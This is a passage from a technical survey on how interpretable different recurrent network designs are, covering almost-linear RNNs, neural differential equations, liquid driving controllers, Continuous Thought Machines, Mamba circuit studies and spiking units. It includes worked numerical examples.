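Eisenmann and colleagues also used exact analysis to prove that when a fixed point or cycle appears, disappears or changes stability in certain ways, the signal that guides training either grows without limit or vanishes. This helps explain why a recurrent network's error can jump suddenly during training. The bit-storing unit loses its memory at a threshold of 1.5 through one of these events, when two fixed points collide at the border between regions.

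### Almost-linear networks

The Mannheim group later took the opposite approach and removed bends. *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues, 2024) introduced networks in which only P of the M units have a ReLU. The others are linear, which makes them simpler than ordinary units. The network has at most 2^P regions, no matter how many linear units it contains.

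With so few regions, a researcher can give each one a letter and describe the network's behaviour as a string. The bit-storing unit shows the idea. If it starts at 2, its next states are 2.5, 3.5 and 4.75, and it then approaches 6. With the letters from the table, this is BBCC, followed by C forever. Brenner and colleagues proved that such strings reliably show what kind of behaviour an almost-linear network has:

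- If the string ends in one letter repeated forever, the network settles at a fixed point.
- If it ends in a repeating block of p letters, the network settles into a cycle of p steps.
- If it never settles into a repeating pattern, neither does the network, as in chaos.

The converse also holds in each case. The proofs assume that the network's activity doesn't grow without limit and that no eigenvalue has a size of exactly 1, which is almost always true of trained networks.

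Two ReLUs were enough for the Lorenz system, and the network used three of its four possible regions. In two of them, the state spirals outwards around an unstable fixed point. The third lies between them and sends the state towards one spiral or the other. One ReLU and two regions were enough for the Rössler system, another standard example of chaos. The state spirals outwards in the first region until it crosses into the second, which returns it after about half a turn. Both descriptions match the simplest piecewise-linear versions that mathematicians had constructed by hand.

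Twenty training runs produced nearly the same regions, while the regions of conventional piecewise-linear networks varied greatly between runs. This consistency matters for interpretability because an explanation that changes whenever someone retrains the network may describe an accident of training more than the system under study.

The method also worked on a recording of a human heartbeat. A network with 100 units and two ReLUs reproduced the signal using three regions. One region corresponded to the Q wave, a small dip just before the main spike of each beat, and the other two to rising and falling activity. The network was about as chaotic as the heartbeat. Small differences grew at a rate of 1.96 per second in the network and 2.19 in the data.

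Results on brain scans are harder to interpret. The four regions of a network with two ReLUs often matched the stages of the mental tasks volunteers did in the scanner, and the network identified the stage with 78% accuracy on average. But the researchers had to reset the network to the real measurements every seven time steps, because it could not sustain realistic activity by itself. They had also trained the ReLU units to help predict the stage, although nothing in the training required the borders between regions to fall where the stages changed.

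The smallest networks reproduce a system's overall layout, but not its exact shape and timing. Matching the Rössler system's shape almost perfectly took ten ReLUs. A network with ten ReLUs has 1,024 possible regions, but one such network used only 45, and four of those accounted for 80% of its states. Brenner and colleagues had no principled way to find the right number of ReLUs from data, and they warn that some systems may be impossible to describe with only a few regions.

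The heartbeat networks from 2022 and 2024 show that, for an analyst who wants exact answers, the number of possible regions is a better first guide to tractability than the number of units. The dendritic network has 30 units with 50 branches each, and therefore about 10⁵¹ possible regions. The almost-linear network has 100 units but only four possible regions. The two studies prepared their data differently and did not compare the networks at equal accuracy, so the almost-linear network may not be a full substitute for the dendritic one.

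### Training a small network by starting with a larger one

A network with few ReLUs can be hard to train, even when a suitable set of weights exists. Tamura and Tanaka proved in *From Redundancy to Minimality* (2026) that a piecewise-linear network with Q separate fixed points must use at least Q regions, provided that no fixed point lies on a border between regions and the network visits each fixed point's region. A system with five fixed points therefore needs at least three ReLUs, because two give only four regions. But networks trained with only this minimum number of ReLUs often failed to learn the system.

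Tamura and Tanaka instead first trained a larger network, for example one with ten ReLUs. They then looked for ReLUs to replace with straight lines. Each replacement removes a border and merges the regions on either side. They ruled out any replacement that would merge two regions that each contain a fixed point, since one region can't hold both. Finally, they retrained the smaller network starting from the larger one's weights, gradually changing the chosen ReLUs into straight lines.

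The method was tested on chaotic systems with several fixed points and on memory tasks in which a network must store two or three bits. It found minimal networks much more often than direct training did, including in cases where direct training rarely succeeded. Extra nonlinear units therefore helped during training even when the finished network didn't need them, so reaching an architecture that looks ideal for analysis may require starting with one that is harder to analyse.

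Researchers can also use almost-linear networks to find out which parts of a task need nonlinearity. In *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, Brenner and Koppe (2026) gradually reduced the nonlinearity in networks trained on a range of sequence tasks. A few nonlinear units in a mostly linear network could implement operations such as gating, in which one signal controls whether another has any effect. When data were scarce or a task required switching between distinct modes, these networks often matched or outperformed fully nonlinear ones.

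### Which starting points lead where

A network's fixed points alone do not show where it will end up from a given starting state. In the bit-storing unit, every start below 1.5 leads to 0 and every start above 1.5 leads to 6. In a network with many state variables, the boundary between two outcomes is a surface that may bend at every border it crosses. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for tracing this surface.

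The method starts from a saddle, a fixed point or cycle that attracts the state in some directions and repels it in others. Within the saddle's own region, the states that lead to it form a flat surface, and the eigenvectors of that region's rule give the surface's exact position. The method samples points on this surface and runs the network backwards from them until they enter neighbouring regions. It then fits a new surface, which may be curved, to the points in each region and repeats the process.

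Running the network backwards requires every state to have exactly one predecessor. Trained networks don't always satisfy this, so Eisenmann and colleagues add a training penalty that encourages it. They report that earlier methods for piecewise-linear systems work only with about five state variables or fewer. They also trace surfaces forwards from a saddle and look for places where the forward and backward surfaces cross, because a crossing establishes that the network is chaotic. They apply the method to recordings from a cortical neuron as well.

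### A richer update rule for neural data

The behaviour of a piecewise-linear network is easy to calculate, but a network can fit its data well and still work differently from the system that produced the data. Versteeg, Sedler and Pandarinath (2022) tested for this in *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models*, using simulated brain recordings whose source they knew. They ran the Arneodo system, a chaotic system with three variables, and converted its state into firing rates for ten simulated neurons. They then generated random spikes at those rates and gave the models only the spikes.

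One type of model used gated recurrent units (GRUs), a standard design in which learned gates control how much of each state variable to keep. The other was a neural differential equation. In a simplified version with fixed time steps, it updates its state as follows:

zₜ = zₜ₋₁ + 0.1 × [W₂ tanh(W₁zₜ₋₁ + b₁) + b₂]

The part in square brackets is an ordinary network with 128 hidden units. All the state variables share it, so the extra complexity is in the update rule and not in any one unit. A designer can enlarge this hidden layer without adding state variables, whereas increasing the capacity of a GRU network requires more of them.

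The neural differential equation reproduced the firing rates well with three state variables, the true number. The GRU network needed about ten to do equally well. Versteeg and colleagues found that the true state could explain 94% of the variation in the state of the three-variable neural differential equation, but at most 69% for any GRU network, a maximum reached with 50 variables. The larger GRU networks predicted the firing rates accurately but also produced a good deal of internal activity with no counterpart in the real system.

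The GRU networks also had misleading fixed points. Those with three variables got the stability of some fixed points wrong, and larger ones added many directions of attraction that the true system lacks. The three-variable neural differential equation generally matched the true fixed points well. An analyst could have described the GRU network's mechanism correctly and still drawn false conclusions about the brain.

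The models have the same number of state variables but very different numbers of parameters. With three variables, the neural differential equation's update rule has 899 parameters, while a GRU network's has only 36. A GRU network with 17 variables would have 918. But no GRU network of any size exceeded 69%, so a shortage of parameters cannot fully explain their worse performance. Versteeg and colleagues found that two features of the neural differential equation mattered most: it has a hidden layer, and it predicts a change to add to the old state, whereas a basic recurrent network predicts the new state from scratch. Removing either feature greatly reduced accuracy. Continuous time, which gives the model its name, made little difference.

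Neural differential equations also needed fewer variables than GRU networks on the Lorenz and Rössler systems, and in larger tests with 100 neurons and up to ten true variables. However, on the Lorenz system, versions with five or ten variables fitted the spikes noticeably better than those with the correct three, so a researcher who chose by fit would have picked too many. All the models also did poorly on fixed points that the data rarely approached. Researchers don't know the true state behind real recordings, so they cannot check whether part of a model's activity is spurious.

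Versteeg, Sedler and colleagues (2024) followed up with ODIN, a related model that can also recover the curved shape that a few underlying variables trace out in the activity of many neurons (*Expressive dynamics models with nonlinear injective readouts enable reliable recovery*).

The drawback of this approach is that an analyst cannot solve for the fixed points region by region, because the tanh curve has no straight segments. Versteeg and colleagues had to search for them numerically, looking for states where the predicted change was close to zero. A three-variable model is easy to draw, but explaining why its state moves as it does still requires explaining its 128 hidden units.

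### A driving controller with 19 neurons

The best-known small network of richer units steers a car. Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2020), in *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, built a controller with 19 neurons and 253 connections, and arranged it in layers inspired by the nervous system of a small worm. Its neurons are liquid time-constant units, whose speed of response depends on their input. A simplified equation for one unit is

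dx/dt = −(1/τ + f) x + f A

Here x is the unit's state, τ is its time constant when it has no input, and A is a constant towards which input pulls the state. The strength of that pull, f, depends on the signals the unit receives. With τ = 1 second and A = 1, the state of a unit without input (f = 0) decays towards zero with a time constant of 1 second. If f rises to 3, the state moves towards 3/(1 + 3) = 0.75 with a time constant of 0.25 seconds. The input therefore changes both the value the state approaches and how fast it approaches it.

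Lechner and colleagues trained the controller on recordings of human driving and used it to keep a car in its lane. Because the controller had only 19 neurons, they could plot each one's activity along the road and see which were active on left or right bends. They also mapped which parts of the camera image most influenced the steering. These maps highlighted the edges of the road and the horizon, while those for some larger networks highlighted more of the roadside.

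Such plots show when a neuron is active, but not what the car would do without it. The 19 neurons also don't receive the image itself. Their input is 32 numbers computed by convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole image. The full system has about 75,000 trainable parameters, most of them in these layers. If the system mistakes a shadow for the edge of the road, the error may arise in the convolutional layers. An influence map can show that the system used that part of the image, but not whether it treated the shadow as the edge of the road.

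In a later test, Chahine, Hasani and colleagues trained drones to fly towards a target and then changed the surroundings (*Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks*, 2023). Liquid networks handled the changes better than other recurrent networks. This is evidence that they learned something more general about the task, but it does not show how the controller works.

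Even a very small network can be hard to explain. *AlgZoo* is a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that nobody has fully interpreted. One of its simplest examples has two hidden ReLU units and ten parameters, and makes about one error in 13,000 inputs. Because it is piecewise linear, an analyst can divide its inputs into wedges and work out the rule in each. The driving controller has 253 connections and units with smoothly varying time constants, so its inputs can't be divided into regions with exact linear rules.

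## Units with their own memory, from Continuous Thought Machines to language models

Each unit in the driving controller carries one number from moment to moment. Each unit in the Continuous Thought Machine (CTM) stores the last 25 or so signals it received and processes them with its own small neural network. Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025), at the Tokyo company Sakana AI, designed the CTM because they think artificial networks lose something important by ignoring the timing of neural activity. They also present it as easier to interpret. In the abstract of the conference version, *Continuous Thought Machines*, they write that it offers "a natural avenue for interpretation", and the company calls the CTM's reasoning "interpretable and human-like" in its announcement, *Introducing Continuous Thought Machines*.

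### One tick of a Continuous Thought Machine

A CTM processes an input, such as a picture of a maze, for a fixed number of internal steps called ticks. At each tick t, it makes three calculations:

aᵗ = f(zᵗ, oᵗ)

zᵢᵗ⁺¹ = gᵢ(the last M values of aᵢ)

Sᵢⱼᵗ = (zᵢ¹zⱼ¹ + zᵢ²zⱼ² + … + zᵢᵗzⱼᵗ) / √t

In the first line, z is the list of all the neurons' activities and o is what an attention mechanism has just retrieved from the picture. A shared network f combines the two and produces one signal, aᵢ, for each neuron. In the second line, neuron i passes its last M signals through its private network gᵢ, which sets its next activity. The third line computes S, a measure of how neurons i and j vary together, which Darlow and colleagues call synchronization. Weighted sums of these S values provide the model's answer and determine which part of the picture the model attends to next.

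Private networks let neurons respond differently to the same history. Suppose two neurons have both received the signals 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. If one weights them by −1, 0 and 1, its output is 0.7, and it detects rising input. If the other weights each by a third, its output is about 0.53, the recent average. (Real private networks also have a hidden layer, so they can compute more complicated functions.)

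Synchronization is simple to calculate by hand. Take a neuron whose activity over four ticks is 1, −1, 1, −1, and compare it with three others:

| Other neuron's activity | Sum of products | Synchronization |
|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 (in step) | 4 | 2 |
| −1, 1, −1, 1 (opposite) | −4 | −2 |
| 1, 1, −1, −1 (slower) | 0 | 0 |

The name is slightly misleading, because two neurons that stay at 1 for four ticks also score 2. A high value can mean that two neurons rise and fall together or just that both are strongly active.

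The order of the ticks also doesn't affect the sum, unless training gives a pair of neurons a decay rate that makes recent ticks count for more. In the image-recognition model, only 3 of the 8,196 pairs used for the answer had any meaningful decay, and in the maze model about 3% of pairs did. The image model's answer therefore depends on which neurons were active together, but hardly at all on when they were active.

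### Counting the private parts

The maze model has 2,048 neurons. Each stores 25 signals and has a private network with 32 hidden units, which makes 25 × 32 + 32 = 832 private weights, not counting biases. Together, the private networks have 1,703,936 weights, about 5% of the model's 31,998,330 parameters. Most of the rest are in the shared network and the layers that process the picture.

The 2,048 neurons can form 2,098,176 pairs, including each neuron's pairing with itself. The model uses only 1,056 of them. It computes its answer from the 528 pairs among 32 neurons and directs attention using the 528 pairs among another 32. The remaining 1,984 neurons can affect the answer only through the shared network.

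This helps an analyst, who has to check only 64 neurons to see what the model reads out directly. But the analyst now has to learn 2,048 response functions instead of one. The private networks contain 65,536 hidden units, and, as with the ELM neuron, an analyst who looks only at the neurons' outputs sees none of them.

Darlow and colleagues treat variety among neurons as a strength. In tests on small photographs from 100 classes, neurons in wider CTMs had less similar activity, though accuracy rose with width up to a point and then fell. Varied neurons may carry more information, but an analyst can't describe a few and assume the others work the same way.

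### Following attention through a maze

The most striking evidence for interpretability comes from mazes. The model receives an image of a maze, 39 by 39 pixels, and has to output the first 100 moves of the route, each of them left, right, up, down or wait. Darlow and colleagues gave attention no information about position, so the model cannot select a location by row and column. It has to direct its attention using its own state and what the parts of the maze look like.

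As the ticks pass, the centre of attention moves along the correct route from start to finish. On routes longer than 100 moves, the researchers let the model run for twice as many ticks as in training, and its attention continued along the part of the route it had never learned to output. They also reran the model from the point where its predicted route ended. With this method, the model solved long routes almost perfectly in mazes of the original size and less reliably in mazes of 99 by 99. An LSTM, a standard recurrent network with gated memory, began to fail after about 20 moves, even though it had more parameters (about 42 million).

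The model continues beyond 100 moves even though training never rewarded it for looking that far, which is good evidence that it learned a procedure for following paths. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026), a later analysis of CTMs that classify images, gives another reason to examine attention. The model converts each picture into a fixed list of features once, and every run starts from the same state, so any difference in activity between two pictures must come in through attention.

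An attention trace is still evidence about the order in which the model reads the maze, and not an explanation of what it does with what it reads. At a fork, an analyst can see which branch attention took, but not how 2,048 private networks and a shared one arrived at that choice. The trace is also coarser than it looks:

- Attention chooses among 100 features in a grid of 10 by 10, so each covers an area about four pixels wide. Convolutional layers computed these features, and each already contains information about its surroundings. Some of the path-finding could happen there.
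- The plotted path averages 16 attention heads. If half of them look at the left side of the maze and half at the right, the average lies in the middle, where none of them is looking.

A stronger test would block attention to one stretch of corridor and check whether the predicted route goes wrong there. It would also help to know how often the trace follows the route when the model's answer is wrong.

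The same applies to photographs, where Sakana AI describes attention moving from a gorilla's eyes to its nose and then its mouth. A person might look at the picture in a similar order, but this does not show that the model uses each feature as a person would.

### Stepwise strategies on parity and arithmetic

In another task, the model receives 64 values, each 1 or −1, and must output for every position whether the product of the values up to that position is positive or negative. A person would go through the list and switch the answer at every −1. One CTM with 100 ticks appeared to do this. Its attention moved from the beginning of the list to the end, and its prediction for each position became certain as attention reached it. Some attention heads attended only to positive values and others only to negative values.

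Training the same design again could produce a different strategy. Darlow and colleagues compared three CTMs with 75 ticks that differed only in their random starting values. One processed the list forwards and another backwards, and both reached perfect accuracy. The third revisited different parts of the list and never fully learned the task. An explanation of one trained CTM may therefore not apply to another, whereas the almost-linear networks were consistent between runs.

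The model did badly on a list containing only 1s, which also casts doubt on the simple reading of its attention. If it went through the list and switched its answer at every −1, this list should be the easiest of all, because the answer never changes. Random lists of 64 values almost never contain only 1s, so the training data probably never included one. The attention pattern suggests a general rule, but what the network learned seems to depend partly on the mix of values in its training lists.

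Other tasks leave readable traces in the model's outputs instead of its attention:

- When sorting 30 numbers, the model paused longer before outputting a number that was much larger than the previous one.
- In an arithmetic task, it saw handwritten digits and then instructions to add or subtract them, keeping only the last digit of each result. For 1 − 9 − 1 + 8 − 8, its output changed to 2, 1, 9 and finally 1, the correct result after each operation.

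The running results in the arithmetic task are easy to check and show that the model calculates along the way. But Darlow and colleagues saw similar behaviour in an LSTM that used one tick per input, so private networks are not necessary for it. With one tick, the LSTM was also more accurate than the CTM. With ten ticks per input, every CTM scored over 96% and no LSTM scored more than 21% in the hardest setting the models had trained on. Darlow and colleagues credit synchronization for this advantage, but on this task they did not test it separately from the private networks.

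The CTM's memory in this task is harder to explain. By the time the model has to answer, the digits are too old to be in any neuron's record of recent signals. The information must be held in the neurons' ongoing activity and the synchronization values, but the model's step-by-step outputs do not show where.

### What happens without the private networks

In *Continuous Thought Machines*, Darlow, Regan and colleagues tested which parts matter by training four models, each with about 9 million parameters, on smaller 15-by-15 mazes. Where they removed the private networks, they added layers to the shared network to make up for the lost parameters.

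| Model | Correct moves (%) | Mazes solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full CTM | 94.6 | 65.9 |
| Without private networks | 82.9 | 35.0 |
| Without synchronization | 85.1 | 37.5 |
| LSTM with synchronization | 82.4 | 33.8 |

The full model solved nearly twice as many mazes as any of the others. The models were matched in parameter count, so private networks seem to be a better use of parameters than a deeper shared network, at least for this task. Each model was trained only twice, but the gap is several times larger than the variation between runs.

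However, the test measures accuracy, so it leaves open whether private networks make the model easier or harder to interpret. If attention in the model without private networks also follows the path, a readable trace does not depend on richer units, and an analyst could get one without having to explain 2,048 private functions. Comparing the traces would require mazes that both models solve.

### Looking for fixed points in a CTM

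The fixed-point analysis used for small recurrent networks is hard to apply to a CTM, even though a CTM works on an unchanging picture. The maze model's state includes 25 remembered signals for each of 2,048 neurons, or 51,200 numbers. Its response functions are also smooth curves, so the exact method of solving for the fixed points in each region of a piecewise-linear network does not apply.

Synchronization can also keep changing after the neurons have settled, unless the pair has a decay rate. If two neurons stay at 1, their sum of products grows by 1 at every tick, and dividing by √t only slows the growth. Their synchronization is 5 after 25 ticks and about 8.7 after 75. Because these values determine the answer and the next attention query, a model without decay never strictly reaches a fixed point, even when every neuron is steady.

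*Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* points out that the Continuous Thought Machine runs for the same number of ticks on every image, in training and in use. Darlow and colleagues show that a user could stop it early once it is certain enough, and that most images would then need fewer than 10 of the 50 ticks. Their training method encourages useful early answers by averaging the error at two ticks, the one with the lowest error and the one with the highest certainty.

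### The Continuous Memory Machine

*Continuous Memory Machines* (Regan, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026), by members of the same group, describes a successor with a longer memory. The Continuous Memory Machine (CMM) keeps the CTM's record of recent signals and adds a second table for information it may need later. At every step, a small transformer reads and updates both tables. The private networks then process the updated record of recent signals.

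The extra memory helps on memory tasks. The CTM had an average squared error of 0.31 when repeating a sequence of 100 lists of numbers, compared with less than 0.05 for the CMM. The CMM also found the right item in a recall task 99.95% of the time.

The CMM's private networks are simpler and easier to read than those in the CTM's maze model. Each computes two weighted sums, u and v, of its neuron's recent signals and outputs u / (1 + e⁻ᵛ), so v controls how much of u gets through. A final step rescales all the neurons' activities together. In the maze task the CMM remembers ten signals per neuron, so each network needs 20 weights, few enough that someone could plot its function and perhaps name it. But its inputs are harder to interpret, because the transformer first mixes in information from other neurons, whereas in a CTM each neuron's record contains only the signals sent to that neuron.

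On mazes of 39 by 39, the CMM solved 61.6% on average and the CTM 37.4%. Both had about 10 million parameters and 50 ticks. The averages hide enormous differences between training runs:

| Model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTM | 18.2% | 82.0% | 12.0% | 37.4% |
| CMM without long-term memory | 86.6% | 42.9% | 1.7% | 43.8% |
| CMM | 71.3% | 22.8% | 90.7% | 61.6% |
| CMM with an LSTM in place of the CTM part | 1.6% | 3.5% | 1.2% | 2.1% |

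The best CTM beat two of the three CMMs. The two averages differ by 24 percentage points, with a standard error of about 30, so we can't conclude from these runs that the CMM is better at mazes. The last row is more convincing, because all three of its runs failed while every CMM solved at least a fifth of the mazes. Something in the CTM part matters a great deal, but the replacement removed the record of signals, the private networks and synchronization together, so we can't tell which of them matters.

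Regan and colleagues also looked at what the transformer reads from the two memories. It can also attend to a "sink", an entry whose content is always zero. In the maze task, the record of recent signals attended entirely to the sink. This is more informative than an ordinary attention map because reading zeros adds nothing, so the long-term memory could not influence the answer. Regan and colleagues suggest that the improvement on mazes comes from the transformer's feed-forward layers, which give the model more computation at each tick. If the long-term memory was unused, the gap between the CMM with it (61.6%) and without it (43.8%) is probably due mostly to chance.

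Regan and colleagues claim that the CMM preserves the CTM's interpretable attention, and illustrate this with a maze in which attention follows the path. The claim would be easier to test with a score, such as the share of ticks in which attention moves forward along the correct route. Comparing the uneven runs would also help. If the CMM that solves 23% of mazes traces paths as neatly as the one that solves 91%, the trace is little evidence of whether the model can find its way.

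On photographs, the CMM's attention also moves between regions. But the CTM, the CMM and even a basic recurrent network had almost the same accuracy, between 89.4% and 89.7%. All three used features from a large pretrained image network, so the recurrent part probably had little to add.

The CMM removes one of the obstacles to fixed-point analysis. Regan and colleagues divide the sum of products by t instead of √t, so two neurons that stay at 1 have a synchronization of 1 at every tick. They made this change so the model could run longer than it had in training.

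### Language models with memory in every channel

CTMs have mostly solved puzzles and small perception tasks. State-space language models show what happens to interpretability when units with memory are used at scale. The best known is Mamba, which Gu and Dao introduced in 2023. It reads text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each of its channels carries a small state h, typically 16 numbers. In slightly simplified form, a channel with input x and output y follows these rules:

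hₜ = exp(ΔₜA) hₜ₋₁ + ΔₜBₜxₜ

yₜ = Cₜ · hₜ

A is a list of fixed negative numbers, one for each entry of the state, while Δ, B and C depend on the current token. If an entry of A is −1, a Δ of 0.1 preserves 90% of the old value and a Δ of 3 preserves only 5%. The model can therefore keep its memory when a token is unimportant and largely overwrite it when a new topic begins.

A Mamba with 370 million parameters has 48 layers of 2,048 channels, and its state contains about 1.6 million numbers. That is far more than the CTM's, but each channel is simpler to analyse. Once the text has determined Δ, B and C, the new state is a linear function of the old one, with no private network in between. An analyst can therefore calculate exactly how much an earlier token contributes to a channel's present output. For example, if A is −1, Δ stays at 0.1, and B and C are constant, an input from ten tokens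 ago counts 37% as much as an equal input now.

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf used this property in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) to write each channel as a table of attention from every token to every earlier one. The tables look like a transformer's, but there are many more of them because each channel has its own. Each table is valid only for the text that produced it, because Δ, B and C depend on the tokens.

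### Do tools for transformers carry over?

Many interpretability methods developed for transformers also work on recurrent language models. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested three methods on two such models, Mamba and RWKV. The first steers a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activity. The second, the tuned lens, translates each layer's activity into a prediction of the next token, which shows how the prediction develops across layers. The third looks for correct answers inside models that have learned to give false ones under certain conditions. Most of the methods worked, and some worked better when the researchers used the models' compressed state.

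Mamba's layers, like a transformer's, read from and add to a shared residual stream. These methods mainly work on the numbers that pass between layers, so they can succeed without anyone understanding the memory inside a channel.

In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied how the 370-million-parameter model completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Their experiments suggested that layer 39 was a bottleneck. Before a channel updates its state, Mamba applies a short convolution that combines the current token with the few before it. In layer 39, this convolution moved information about each name one position forward, and the layer's state then stored the names in a linear form. They also adapted an automatic circuit-finding method to the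 model. They describe the result as a partial reverse-engineering.

Junxuan Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared Mamba with a transformer more broadly by training sparse autoencoders on both. They found that most features in one had a similar counterpart in the other. They also examined induction, in which a model that has seen "B" follow "A" earlier in the text predicts "B" when "A" appears again. The induction circuits had a similar structure in the two architectures, except that Mamba tended to write information about a token into its state one position late. This fits the shift that Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found in layer 39.

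Similar results hold for facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), Sharma, Atkinson and Bau changed the model's activity at different points while it completed factual statements. As in transformers, the middle layers mattered most at the last token of the subject, and later layers did at the end of the prompt. The researchers could also insert new facts by editing weights with a method designed for transformers.

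Work from 2025 found clearer differences. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues blocked the flow of information between chosen tokens in two generations of Mamba. Some of the patterns they found matched those in transformers, but not all. In *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, Arora, Rathi and colleagues trained small models to memorise pairs of items and recall one when shown the other. Transformers linked the items when the pair appeared in the text. Mamba was nearly as accurate, but it linked them only at the end and depended on its short convolution to do so.

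Two architectures can give the same answers but differ in when and where they compute them, so judging them by behaviour alone can be misleading. This also complicates the finding that induction circuits are alike, though the two studies used different models and tasks. Both differences involve Mamba's short convolution, an ordinary component that is easy to overlook beside the more unusual state.

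On this evidence, existing tools can still work on a language model whose units have memory. But Mamba may be a favourable case, because its state updates are linear once the text is fixed. The private networks in a CTM are nonlinear, so tools that work on Mamba might reveal much less about them.

### The Dragon Hatchling

In *The Dragon Hatchling* (2025), Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues at the company Pathway introduced a language model intended to be interpretable from the start. It puts the memory on the connections between neurons instead of inside the neurons. In simplified form, the strength σᵢⱼ of a connection changes with each token as follows:

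new σᵢⱼ = r × old σᵢⱼ + yᵢxⱼ

Here xⱼ and yᵢ are the activities of the two neurons, and r sets how quickly the memory fades. With r at 0.9, a connection of strength 0.5 rises to 1.45 if both activities are 1, and falls to 0.45 if either is 0. The ordinary weights stay fixed while the model processes its input, so these changing connections are its working memory.

Kosowski and colleagues report that the model performs about as well as GPT-2, an early transformer language model, of the same size, from 10 million to 1 billion parameters. Its neurons' activities are never negative, and only about 5% of neurons are active at a time. They also report connections that each have a single meaning. One became stronger when the text mentioned currencies and another when it mentioned countries, in French as well as English.

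If such connections are common, an analyst could read part of what the model is currently representing from a list of strong connections, which is not possible with the entries of Mamba's state. But a few clear examples do not show how common they are. A model with 10,000 neurons has 100 million possible connections, and a search through them would probably find some that follow almost any topic. The version of the model that runs efficiently on graphics processors stores a compressed summary of the connections, so the analyst has to reconstruct the strength of a single connection, which the model does not use directly.

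The evidence that individual connections have single meanings comes from the model's developers. Applying Korznikov and colleagues' naming test to randomly chosen connections would be more demanding, and would also allow a comparison with a transformer of the same size. To test whether the currency label describes what that connection does, researchers could weaken the connection and check whether only the model's handling of currencies gets worse.

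## Spiking units

Spiking units also have a memory, usually a single number called the voltage. The rest of the network never receives this number, only the unit's all-or-nothing spikes. Engineers are interested in these units mainly because specialised low-power chips can run them efficiently. Some of the standard tools for understanding networks do not work on spikes, although a list of ones and zeros is easy to read.

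### Five time steps of an integrate-and-fire unit

The most common design is the leaky integrate-and-fire unit. In a slightly simplified version of the form that Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019), in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks*, give, it follows two rules:

Uₜ = β Uₜ₋₁ + Iₜ − Sₜ₋₁

Sₜ = 1 if Uₜ is at least 1, otherwise 0

Here U is the voltage, I is the weighted sum of the incoming spikes, and S is the output. The leak β is the share of the voltage that remains after each step. The threshold is 1, and subtracting S resets the voltage after a spike. With β = 0.8 and a steady input of 0.5, the first five steps are:

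| Step | Voltage kept | Input | Reset | New voltage | Spike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | no |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.90 | no |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.22 | yes |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.48 | no |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.88 | no |

The next spike comes at step 6. The unit outputs zero at both step 1 and step 2, although it is much closer to firing at step 2, so an analyst who records only spikes misses part of its state.

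Solving for fixed points region by region, as with ReLU networks, shows that this unit has none. If the unit stays silent, a fixed point must satisfy U = 0.8U + 0.5, which gives 2.5, but a unit at 2.5 would fire. If it fires at every step, the equation becomes U = 0.8U + 0.5 − 1, which gives −2.5, but a unit at −2.5 would be silent. Because a steady input produces a rhythm instead of a settled state, the analyst has to look for repeating cycles or average over time.

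Averaging can lose information, because the timing of spikes matters. Two inputs of 0.6 in consecutive steps bring the voltage to 1.08, and the unit fires. If the second input comes three steps after the first, the voltage reaches only 0.91 and the unit does not fire. *Spiking Neural Networks* (Biccari, 2025) uses spike times to encode values in a proof that spiking networks can approximate any continuous function.

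### When spikes average out to a ReLU

An analyst can sometimes safely ignore timing. Suppose a unit has no leak (β = 1) and its reset subtracts the threshold, as above. A steady input of 0.3 then produces 30 spikes in 100 steps, an input of 0.6 produces 60, and a negative input produces none. The firing rate is max(0, I), capped at one spike per step, so over time the unit behaves like a ReLU.

Lu and Xu (2022), in *Linear leaky-integrate-and-fire neuron model based spiking neural networks*, worked out how the parameters of leaky units with a similar reset correspond to those of ReLU units under certain conditions. Engineers use such correspondences to convert trained ReLU networks into spiking ones. An analyst can then study the original network with ordinary tools, as long as the spiking copy stays close to it.

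The correspondence can fail in several ways:

- Few time steps. In four steps, a unit can only have a rate of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. An input of 0.3 produces a single spike, for a rate of 0.25.
- Reset to zero. Some designs set the voltage to zero after a spike and discard whatever exceeded the threshold. Without a leak, every steady input from 0.5 to just under 1 then makes the unit fire at every second step.
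- Changing inputs. An input of 1 followed by −1 adds up to zero, for which a ReLU outputs zero. But the spiking unit fires at the first input and cannot take the spike back. If the inputs arrive in the opposite order, it stays silent.
- Leak. A leaky unit never fires if its input is too weak, and its rate then rises along a curve.

Biccari gives an exact formula for this curve in continuous time. With a steady input I above the threshold θ, the time between spikes is τ ln[I/(I − θ)], where τ sets how quickly the voltage leaks away. The table uses τ = 10 milliseconds and θ = 1, and compares the resulting rate with 100 × (I − 0.5), the straight line it approaches for strong inputs.

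| Input | Spikes per second | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 50 |
| 1.1 | 42 | 60 |
| 1.5 | 91 | 100 |
| 2.0 | 144 | 150 |
| 4.0 | 348 | 350 |

A ReLU therefore describes a leaky unit well when the input is strong and steady, but poorly near the threshold. Networks that engineers train directly with spikes often run for only a few steps, so an analyst cannot assume that the units' spikes average out.

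### The missing gradient

Many explanation methods rely on gradients, which measure how much a network's output would change if some number inside it changed slightly. A spiking unit's output jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else, so its gradient is undefined at the threshold and zero everywhere else. This is a problem both for these explanation methods and for training by gradient descent.

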